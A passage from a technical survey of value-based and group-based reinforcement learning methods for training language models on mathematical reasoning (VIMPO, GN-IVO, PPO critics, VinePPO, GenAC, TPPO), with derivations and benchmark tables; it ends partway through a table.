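At the start of training this is zero, so wrong answers have no effect, while correct ones get a strong push of $1/\beta$. If the model later makes a wrong answer more likely, the loss pulls it back towards the reference policy. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers never pushes their probability below the reference policy's.

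That is true only while the value at the prompt stays near its starting point. In the A/B tree with $\beta$ = 0.5, the value should rise by 1.43 during training. A wrong answer that still has its reference probability would then receive a push of −1.43, which makes it less likely, so the value should act as a baseline, as it does in OREO. But at $\beta$ = 0.02, the value would have to rise by about 49 on a problem that the reference policy solves half the time, and small updates may never move the logits that far.

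The researchers fix this by subtracting the average reward of all the answers to the same problem. If half are correct, the rewards become +0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, so wrong answers affect training from the first update. This worked best of the three reward schemes they tested. Rewards of +1 and −1 could make performance worse. They double the gap between correct and wrong answers, which is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so the weaker penalty may partly explain this.

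Subtracting the average requires several answers to each problem, so the remedy gives up TBRM's ability to learn from a single one.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Lianfa Li, 2026) makes the same trade-off. The method compares each answer's TBRM residual with the average residual of the other answers to the same problem. This cancels $v_\theta(x)$, which removes the problem of the starting value. The resulting loss is close to CoPG's, although the method also keeps TBRM's original loss with a weight of 1% to 20%. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, Li reports less noisy gradients than with plain TBRM. The model solved 84% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 74% for a policy-gradient method that also uses groups.

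Li also turns some wrong answers into correct ones by changing the question. If the model was supposed to reach 24 but its calculation gives 30, the method changes the target to 30 and treats the answer as a success. This raised first-attempt accuracy from 56% to 64%. It works because almost any result in Countdown is the right answer to another valid question, which is not true of most mathematics problems.

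## VIMPO and GN-IVO: using groups of answers in place of a value network

ReVal worked best when it compared each reward with the average reward for the same problem. Two other methods from 2026 are designed around groups of answers to the same problem. Value-Implicit Policy Optimization (VIMPO; Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the group's average reward as the value at the prompt. Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization (GN-IVO) compares the answers within a group so that the value at the prompt cancels. Both derive the values of partial solutions from the policy's log-ratios, so neither needs a value network.

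### Deriving VIMPO's value loss

VIMPO uses ordinary values, which count future rewards but not future KL charges. Kang and colleagues assume that at each token the best policy maximises the expected action value minus the KL charge for that token alone:

$$\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^*(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

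The solution multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{Q^*/\beta}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and subtracting its average over the policy's own choices gives

$$\beta\big(\ell^*_t - \text{KL}^*_t\big) = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Here $\text{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at position $t$, which equals the average log-ratio there. The soft Bellman equation has no such term because soft values already include the penalty.

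With an outcome reward, the value of a partial solution is therefore the value at the prompt plus a running total of $\beta(\ell^*_t - \text{KL}^*_t)$. After the last token no reward remains, so the value there must be zero:

$$0 = V^*(x) + \beta\sum_t \big(\ell^*_t - \text{KL}^*_t\big) - R.$$

The optimal policy in this equation is unknown. VIMPO borrows a step from DPO and puts the policy in training in its place. It also replaces $V^*(x)$ with $\bar R$, the average reward of the group of answers to the problem. Squaring the mismatch gives the value loss:

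$$\mathcal{L}_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\beta\sum_t \big(\ell_t - \text{sg}[\text{KL}_t]\big) - (R - \bar R)\Big]^2.$$

The stop-gradient prevents the model from lowering the loss by changing the KL term instead of the log-ratios of the tokens it generated. Like TBRM, VIMPO fits one equation per answer, but VIMPO's starting value comes from actual rewards, so the arbitrary level of the logits is not a problem.

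### Why VIMPO uses ordinary values

Ordinary values let VIMPO compute a token's advantage without estimating future KL penalties. They also let researchers control how the penalty enters each part of the loss. Kang and colleagues consider this control useful because reducing or removing the penalty can improve reasoning.

However, VIMPO's condition does not describe the best policy for the usual objective. In the A/B tree with $\beta$ = 0.5, a policy that satisfies the condition chooses A 65% of the time, while the best policy chooses it 73% of the time. They differ because reaching a correct answer after B requires moving further from the reference policy, and ordinary values do not count that later move against choosing B at the first step.

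The difference grows as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta$ = 0.0005, the setting in the main experiments, a policy that met the condition would almost never fail after either step, so it would choose A 50% of the time, while the best policy would choose it 80% of the time. Training is unlikely to reach such a policy. If half the answers in a group are correct, the target for the sum of $\ell_t - \text{KL}_t$ over a correct answer is 1,000, which would require an enormous change in probability.

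### The token-level update

The value loss pushes every token in an answer equally. Early in training, the push is roughly proportional to $R - \bar R$, which is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. So, as in GRPO, every token in a solution that opens with A and then fails is penalised, including those in A.

VIMPO gets its token-level credit from a second update, which uses the advantage

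$$\hat A_t = \beta\big(\ell_t - \text{KL}_t\big).$$

It rescales these advantages across the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, treats them as constants, and uses them in PPO's clipped loss, $\mathcal{L}_A$. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_V + c_A\mathcal{L}_A$, where $c_A$ sets the strength of this "actor" update. A variant adds later tokens' advantages with decreasing weights, as PPO often does.

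Once the value loss has made A more likely than it was under the reference policy, the opening A has a positive advantage even in a solution that fails, because the reward does not enter this advantage directly. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens equal probability and training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. Before multiplication by $\beta$, their advantages are +0.16 and −0.24, whether or not the first token is the better choice.

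The actor update therefore reinforces changes that training has already made to the model. Averaged over tokens sampled from the model, the unclipped update with these one-token advantages follows the gradient that increases the KL divergence from the reference policy. This can speed up learning if the value loss has moved the model in the right direction, but it cannot correct a move in the wrong direction.

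The ablation fits this account. Over the first 200 steps, VIMPO improved without the actor update, but with $c_A$ = 0.005 it learned much faster, moved much further from the reference policy and wrote longer answers. A run with higher values of both $\beta$ and $c_A$ improved quickly for 50 steps, then levelled off near the accuracy of the version without the actor update.

### Results on Qwen3-4B-Base

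Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 54,400 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty and averaged its loss over all tokens in the batch. "Naive GRPO" first averages within each answer, as the original method does. The scores are percentages correct, averaged over 32 answers per problem for AIME and based on one answer for the other benchmarks:

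| Benchmark | Starting model | Naive GRPO | GRPO | VIMPO | GRPO, 25% of rewards flipped, 200 steps | VIMPO, 25% of rewards flipped, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.0 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.6 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 14.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 18.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Average | 21.1 | 36.6 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 35.9 |

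With correct rewards, VIMPO leads GRPO by 2.1 points on average. Its largest lead, 3.2 points on AIME 2025, is about as large as the gap between the two versions of GRPO on that test.

Each result comes from a single training run, and scores vary between runs. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO using ten random seeds and found standard deviations of 1.1 points on AIME 2024, 1.4 on MATH-500 and 0.7 on OlympiadBench. If Qwen3-4B-Base varies as much, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 1.6, 1.9 and 1.0 points. VIMPO leads GRPO on these tests by 2.4, 2.0 and 0.8 points, so it may well be better, but one run of each method is not enough to establish that.

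Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two coefficients only coarsely and did not tune shared settings, such as the learning rate, separately for each method. They acknowledge that their experiments cover only mathematics and one model size, and that without a carefully tuned PPO baseline they cannot show whether VIMPO's token-level credit is as good as a trained critic's. They also note that computing the KL term exactly requires both models' full next-token probabilities at every position, which could take a lot of computing resources for larger models or longer answers.

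The only evidence on the token-level signal itself is one case study. The task was to count the different characters that can be assembled from a toy's parts, and the trained model gave one correct answer, 64, and one wrong answer, 216. The wrong answer came from counting "both sets" of a part as an extra option. VIMPO's advantages were unfavourable near that mistake and broadly agreed with estimates from 32 continuations at each of ten points. The comparison rescales both curves to the same range, so it does not test whether the sizes of the advantages are right.

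### Training with corrupted rewards

In the noise test, each reward had an independent 25% chance of being flipped. After 200 steps, VIMPO led GRPO by 3.7 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO is less sensitive to wrong labels because its actor update does not use each reward directly. The log-ratios in that update come from many earlier rewards, so some random errors could average out.

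Faster learning could also explain the result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that random errors mostly slow training down. The errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, here 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The signal points in the right direction as long as this factor is positive, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also assumes. A method that learns faster would therefore be ahead at step 200 even if noise slowed both methods equally. The benchmark scores with correct rewards come from the end of training, so we cannot use them to tell the two explanations apart.

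GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. GRPO would normally learn nothing from them, but if each reward has a 25% chance of being flipped, there is a 90% chance that at least one answer receives a reward of 1. If exactly one does, its advantage is about +2.6, compared with +1 for a correct answer in a half-correct group. In VIMPO's value loss, the corresponding numbers are 0.875 and 0.5. Testing GRPO without the division as a baseline would have shown how much this matters.

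Real verifiers rarely make errors like these. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of correct ones on average. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage than random ones. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced first-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

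Wrong reference answers are another systematic error, because the checker rewards the same mistake every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8–10 points lower when trained with entirely wrong reference answers than with correct ones. With half the answers wrong, five improved algorithms did no better than basic GRPO. Zhu and Kang did not test VIMPO, whose actor update could reinforce a consistent error as readily as a correct step.

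### GN-IVO: comparing partial solutions within a group

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, keep the soft values that VIMPO gives up. They start from the fact that the best policy makes a partial solution $y_{<t}$ more or less likely according to its soft value:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{<t} \mid x)} = e^{(V^*(x,\,y_{<t}) - V^*(x))/\beta}.$$

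The unknown constant is $V^*(x)$, which is the same for every partial solution to a given problem. GN-IVO samples $K$ answers to the problem from the reference policy and cuts them all after the same randomly chosen step. Write $\rho_i$ for the policy's probability of the $i$-th partial solution divided by the reference policy's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GN-IVO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}\Big], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\beta}}.$$

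The fraction is each partial solution's share of the group's total. $V^*(x)$ would multiply every $\rho$ by the same factor, so it cancels. The weights $w_i$ are the target shares, which depend on the rewards of the complete answers.

In the A/B tree with $\beta$ = 0.5, suppose a group has two answers, one opening with A and the other with B. After the opening step, $e^{V^*/\beta}$ is 6.11 for A and 2.28 for B, so A's share of their sum should be 73%. This is also the best policy's probability of choosing A, because the reference policy chooses A and B equally often. A single pair may give a misleading target, for instance when the A answer fails, but the average over many pairs is right.

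Choi and colleagues prove this in general for a version with unnormalised weights, $e^{R_i/\beta}$. With unlimited data and model capacity, and any group size above one, the values that minimise the loss equal the true soft values plus a constant. The constant can depend on the problem and the cut position but not on the text, so it does not change the best policy. The proof uses the formula behind Q♯, in which $e^{V^*/\beta}$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations.

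The guarantee does not fully cover the normalised weights that GN-IVO uses in practice for stability. Suppose two equally likely openings lead to success 40% and 10% of the time, with $\beta$ = 0.1 and groups of two. The unnormalised loss makes the policy choose the better opening 80% of the time, which is optimal, but the normalised loss makes it do so only 65% of the time. The difference comes from pairs in which both answers fail. These pairs have almost no influence on the unnormalised loss, but they count as much as any other pair in the normalised loss and pull the two openings towards equal probability. Larger groups reduce this effect.

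The training procedure also limits how much the implicit values contribute. After each iteration, GN-IVO replaces the reference policy with the new policy. The published algorithm shows one gradient step per iteration, so every $\rho_i$ is 1 when the gradient is computed, and every token before the cut gets the weight $w_i - 1/K$. This is close to GRPO applied to the beginning of an answer, with early steps updated more often than late ones. The implicit values affect the update only if training takes several gradient steps on the same group.

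Replacing the reference policy also weakens the penalty, as ReVal's resets do. Zhang, Hong and colleagues prove for their own method that $n$ such rounds are equivalent to one round with $\beta/n$. Choi and colleagues add a separate KL penalty towards the initial model, which limits how far the policy drifts from it.

### Comparison with the cancellation in DPO

DPO removes $V^*(x)$ by subtracting one answer's log-ratio from another's. GN-IVO removes it by division, which is the same operation before taking logarithms. If a group has two answers, the cut comes at the end and the temperature in the weights approaches zero, the higher-scoring answer gets all the weight. The loss then becomes

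$$-\log \sigma\big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

which is DPO's loss with its $\beta$ set to 1. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, had already derived DPO in this way from InfoNCA, a loss of the same form for whole answers.

At an ordinary temperature, GN-IVO uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. Like CoPG, it sets a finite target gap of $1/\beta$ between the log-ratios of a correct and a wrong answer, and it can also learn from a pair of correct answers.

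GN-IVO also extends the cancellation to partial solutions. It measures every partial solution from the prompt, which all the answers share, and so avoids the separate normalising terms of token-by-token methods such as TokenRatio.

GN-IVO fits only shares, so its loss also allows the probability of preferred answers to fall, as happens with DPO. Chen, He and colleagues saw the same fall with InfoNCA and proposed a second loss that fits each answer's absolute level. GN-IVO keeps sampling new answers, which may limit the problem. VIMPO's value loss gives each answer its own target.

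Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO), the method in *GVPO++*, links the two approaches. Zhang, Hong and colleagues point out that $V^*(x)$ cancels whenever the weights on a group's log-probabilities add up to zero. DPO's two weights, one positive and one negative, are the simplest case. GVPO's loss for an answer is

$$\Big[\beta\big(\ell_\theta(y) - \bar\ell\,\big) - (R - \bar R)\Big]^2,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average log-ratio. VIMPO's value loss differs only in subtracting the KL terms along the answer instead of $\bar\ell$. However, GVPO's loss has the best policy for the usual objective as its only minimum, so a group can take the place of a soft starting value as easily as an ordinary one. What GVPO lacks is VIMPO's token-level advantage.

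GVPO's results show why repeated runs matter. In the main comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GVPO beat GRPO by an average of 5.3 points over five benchmarks. On the 1.5B model, its average lead over ten seeds was 1.2 points.

### GN-IVO's results on reasoning

For mathematics, Choi and colleagues trained two models on MATH with no preference labels. One part of the reward was for a correct final answer and the other for putting the answer in the required box. The table gives percentages correct with greedy decoding:

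| Model and method | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, starting model | 27.5 | 25.7 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, online DPO | 22.5 | 25.3 | 15.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OREO | 27.5 | 25.7 | 15.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 35.0 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GN-IVO | 42.5 | 26.1 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 19.8 |
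| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, starting model | 52.5 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, online DPO | 57.5 | 27.2 | 36.2 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, OREO | 55.0 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GRPO | 60.0 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 26.6 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GN-IVO | 62.5 | 31.6 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 35.4 |

GN-IVO beats GRPO by 2.0 points on average with Llama and 3.0 with Qwen, but these leads depend on very few problems. One problem is worth 2.5 points on AMC and 3.3 on AIME. With each model, GN-IVO solved four more problems than GRPO across AMC and AIME, which accounts for most or all of the average lead. With three attempts per problem, GN-IVO matched or beat GRPO on nine of the ten tests.

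The larger leads over OREO and online DPO are harder to interpret because GN-IVO, like GRPO, sampled a group of $K$ answers to each problem, while OREO used one and online DPO two. Choi and colleagues attribute OREO's weak results to the difficulty of training an accurate value network, but OREO also learned from fewer answers. They tested the benefit of cutting answers at intermediate steps only on dialogue, summarisation and image prompts, so the mathematics results do not show how much of GN-IVO's lead comes from step-level credit.

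## Value networks inside PPO: why they failed on long reasoning and how they were repaired

VIMPO and GN-IVO derive values from log-ratios, so they don't need a value network. PPO trains one, called the critic, and uses its predictions to set how strongly to reinforce each token. By late 2025, most open-source projects had stopped using critics for reasoning. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that critics failed because of how researchers built and trained them, and that they can be made to work.

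### From prediction errors to advantages

PPO's critic $V_\phi$ outputs one number for each state. The prediction error at a token is the reward plus the value predicted after the token, minus the value predicted before it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

With an outcome reward, the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ at every token before the last is the change in predicted value. At the last token, it is the final reward minus the last prediction. If the critic were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the true advantage of every token.

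Critics are not exact, so PPO also uses later errors. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from the current token onward and multiplies each by a further factor of $\lambda$ for every token of distance:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda$ = 0, the advantage estimate uses only the current token's error. At $\lambda$ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the final reward minus the value predicted before the token.

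Suppose a solution from the A/B tree opens with A and then fails, and the critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after A. The two errors are +0.3 and −0.8. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the advantage of the opening is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1. The table shows the advantage of the opening at three settings, and what happens on average if the critic wrongly predicts 0.4 after A:

| λ | A, then failure | A, then success | Average for A, exact critic | Average for A, wrong critic |
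|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

When the critic is exact, the advantage estimates are correct on average at every $\lambda$ and less noisy at lower $\lambda$. Errors in the critic bias the estimates when $\lambda$ is low, and more data does not remove that bias. At $\lambda$ = 1, these errors only add noise, but the method again penalises a good opening whenever the solution fails.

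PPO then uses the advantages to update the policy. Write $\rho_t$ for the current policy's probability of a token divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\epsilon$, often 0.2, limits how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability. The critic has its own loss, usually the squared difference between its predictions and the final reward.

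PPO uses the value differently from OREO, DVO and TBRM. Those methods put the policy's log-ratio inside a squared error, so the value equation sets a target for the policy, and the updates shrink as the policy approaches it. In PPO, the value only helps to compute the advantage, which weights each token's update. A positive advantage makes a token more likely whatever its current log-ratio. PPO's loss works with advantages from any source, and GRPO uses the same clipped loss with advantages computed from group averages. Researchers can therefore replace the critic, change nothing else and measure the effect of better value estimates.

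### Cost and inaccurate predictions

Memory was one reason to drop critics. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB for its weights and optimiser, which doubles PPO's memory use. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an iteration of GRPO takes about 0.6 times as many arithmetic operations as one of PPO. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax all trained recent reasoning or agent systems without a value network. However, *S3AC* (2026) reports training with a critic at 397 billion parameters, so size alone does not rule critics out.

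The other reason was the accuracy of PPO's critic, which Kazemnejad and colleagues measured on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B. From each reasoning step, they had the model finish the solution 256 times and took the fraction of correct solutions as the true value. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 0.05 of that fraction. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training.

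The critics in these experiments scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on explained variance, a standard measure of fit, but a critic can score well on that measure by separating easy problems from hard ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the critic five possible next steps for the same partial solution, and for most of training it picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20%. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, where the outcome should be easier to predict. The researchers suggest that the critic had memorised openings that resembled its training data and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed.

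Later measurements agree. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic's predictions rise when a solution improves and fall when it gets worse. (OREO and ReVal have different first authors, also named Wang.) They estimated the true value at nine points along each answer, using 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction between points. The critic of an ordinary PPO run was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one answer, the true value fell by 0.99 when the model wrongly claimed that an equation had a single solution, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

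*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this problem value flattening. PPO's critics distinguish between answers but miss changes in value within an answer. With an outcome reward, every position in an answer has the same training target, 0 or 1, so a critic can fit the data fairly well by predicting nearly the same number throughout.

A flat critic can still be useful for grading. *Unlocking the Critic* takes a critic from a PPO run on mathematics, freezes and calibrates it, and uses its scores as the only reward for further training. With scores rounded to 0 or 1 and answers limited to 5,120 tokens, this training performed as well as PPO with a verifier. Judging a whole solution therefore seems much easier for a critic than finding the step where the solution went wrong.

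### VinePPO: replacing the critic with continuations

VinePPO tests how much accurate value estimates improve PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's settings but replaced the critic with sampling. For every step of an answer, the current model writes nine continuations, and the fraction that succeed serves as the step's value estimate. The advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it, as in GAE at $\lambda$ = 0, so an opening with A keeps its credit even if the solution fails.

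VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, which is surprisingly high for nine samples. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Most partial solutions must therefore have had a chance of success close to 0 or 1, where sampling produces little noise. The estimates are still rough for partial solutions with an intermediate chance of success, and these matter most for credit assignment.

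VinePPO nevertheless beat PPO, GRPO and DPO-based training on both GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one. But it needed fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. Sampling more continuations also gave better results than sampling one or three. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values and advantages, so these results are strong evidence that poor credit assignment was limiting PPO's performance. The method is less attractive for longer answers because they have more steps to continue from and each continuation takes longer.

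### Starting values and fading rewards

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) gives two causes for PPO's failure on long chains of reasoning, and its method, VC-PPO, includes a fix for each.

The first cause is the critic's initialization. Researchers usually copy the critic from the fine-tuned language model or a reward model and give it a new output layer. Its first predictions are poor estimates of the policy's chance of success, but PPO immediately uses them to update the policy. According to the paper, before the critic has learned anything, these updates can destroy the model's tendency to reason at length. VC-PPO first keeps the policy fixed and pretrains the critic on the results of the policy's answers, then starts to update both.

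The second cause is that the final reward fades with distance. At $\lambda$ = 0.95, its weight in a token's advantage is 0.006 at a distance of 100 tokens and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. In a long solution, the updates for early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions. If the critic's own training targets use the same $\lambda$, they also depend mostly on its later predictions, so the reward is slow to affect the early values. VC-PPO trains the critic with $\lambda$ = 1, so that its target at every token is the actual reward, while the policy can keep a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. The paper reports large improvements over ordinary PPO on AIME, Codeforces programming problems and GPQA science questions.

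*VAPO* (2025), which shares several researchers with VC-PPO, goes on to adjust the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of each answer:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long answer. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.99975 for an 8,000-token answer, and the weight is about 0.14 in both cases. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.998, the weight at the first token of the longer answer would be 10⁻⁷.

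VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic. It lets probabilities rise by up to 28% before clipping applies, compared with 20% for decreases, and adds a term that directly raises the probability of correct answers. Comparing the full method with GRPO therefore does not isolate the effect of the value network.

Evidence that critic-based methods outperform critic-free training is mixed. Wei and colleagues list VAPO among the critic-based methods with strong reported results relative to GRPO, but note that such comparisons typically use one batch size (512 for VAPO) and few kinds of task. Wang and colleagues used VAPO as a baseline for TPPO. On seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, VAPO averaged 32.0%, below GRPO at 35.4% and PPO at 34.6%. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 37.6%, against 38.5% for GRPO and 37.5% for PPO. But their PPO already used $\lambda$ = 1, so the reward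 did not decay on its way back to earlier tokens, and VAPO's length adjustment had little to correct.

VC-PPO did better in a retest by Shan and colleagues. Over three training runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 50.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.0% for GRPO. The lead is small, but the worst VC-PPO run beat the best GRPO run.

### GenAC: a critic that reasons before it predicts

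Shan and colleagues argue that pretraining and better targets are not enough, because a standard critic must predict the value in a single pass through the network. They cite a theoretical result that computing values can be as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve all such problems in one pass. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve them. The result shows that a standard critic cannot compute some value functions, but it does not show that the values of mathematics solutions are among them.

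In a more direct test, they kept Qwen3-8B-Base fixed and trained standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs at each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and the error varied widely between runs of the same size.

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) divides each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. For each partial solution, the critic writes an analysis, typically 300 tokens long, and then rates the chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. Even with this information, GPT-5, a far more capable model, predicted the 8B model's success less accurately than the trained critic did, with a mean squared error of 0.129 against 0.051.

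Training begins with fine-tuning on GPT-5's analyses, which mainly teaches the critic the format. Reinforcement learning then trains the critic with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$ for predicting $\hat v$ when the solution's outcome is $R$. The average reward is highest when the critic predicts the true probability of success. If that probability is 0.8, predicting 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, while predicting 1 earns 0.80. The critic and policy then train together.

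On problems like those in training, GenAC's critic had a mean squared error of 0.053, compared with 0.067 for a standard critic. This is a modest improvement, equivalent to a typical error of 0.23 instead of 0.26. The difference was larger on unfamiliar problems, with mean squared errors on AIME 2024 of 0.025 for GenAC's critic and 0.052 for the standard one. GenAC's critic was also better at choosing the best next segment. It was right 71% of the time with two candidates and 33% with eight, compared with 60% and 20% for the standard critic. Guessing among eight would be right 12.5% of the time.

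All the methods in the main experiment shared one policy-update procedure, so the comparison with VC-PPO isolates the critic. The scores are percentages correct, averaged over 16 answers per problem:

| Benchmark | GRPO, mean of three runs | VC-PPO, mean of three runs | GenAC, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.1 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
| MATH-500 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
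| AIME 2025 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Minerva Math | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Average | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

GenAC leads VC-PPO by about one point. The whole lead comes from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC. On the other four benchmarks, the methods are within half a point of each other. GenAC's single run beat all three VC-PPO runs, the closest by only 0.7 points.

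The experiment may also understate what a better critic can do. It used $\lambda$ = 1, so a segment's advantage was the final reward minus the value before it, and the critic's ability to compare next steps had little direct effect. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted value is 0.6 after several correct steps and 0.1 after a conceptual error. With a final reward of 0, the faulty step has an advantage of −0.6 before normalisation, and the later steps have −0.1. The correct steps before the error also have negative advantages.

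Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and that its whole run, including pretraining, needs 4.5 times as much as GRPO's. All methods were trained for 200 steps, so the results do not show how GRPO would have done with the same amount of computation. The researchers calculated how much computation would be saved by using longer segments or training the critic on only some of its predictions, but did not test how these changes would affect accuracy.

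### TPPO: adding up evidence in log-odds

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds the change in value into the critic. If $V$ is the probability of success, its log-odds are $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes the log-odds by

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{correct})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}.$$

In the A/B tree, 80% of correct solutions open with A, but only 20% of wrong ones do. Choosing A therefore adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds of a correct solution. The log-odds start at 0, so this raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8.

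A standard critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big).$$

TPPO's critic trains on the final outcome with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and needs no extra answers or step labels. Each number it outputs affects all later predictions, so the errors at all those positions contribute to that number's update. Each number is the difference between two successive log-odds, so a standard critic could in principle represent exactly the same values, and the new design can only make them easier to learn.

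Wang and colleagues compared TPPO with other methods, using eight answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks. SPPO is a variant of PPO that predicts one value per problem and uses it as the baseline for every token:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 23.1 |
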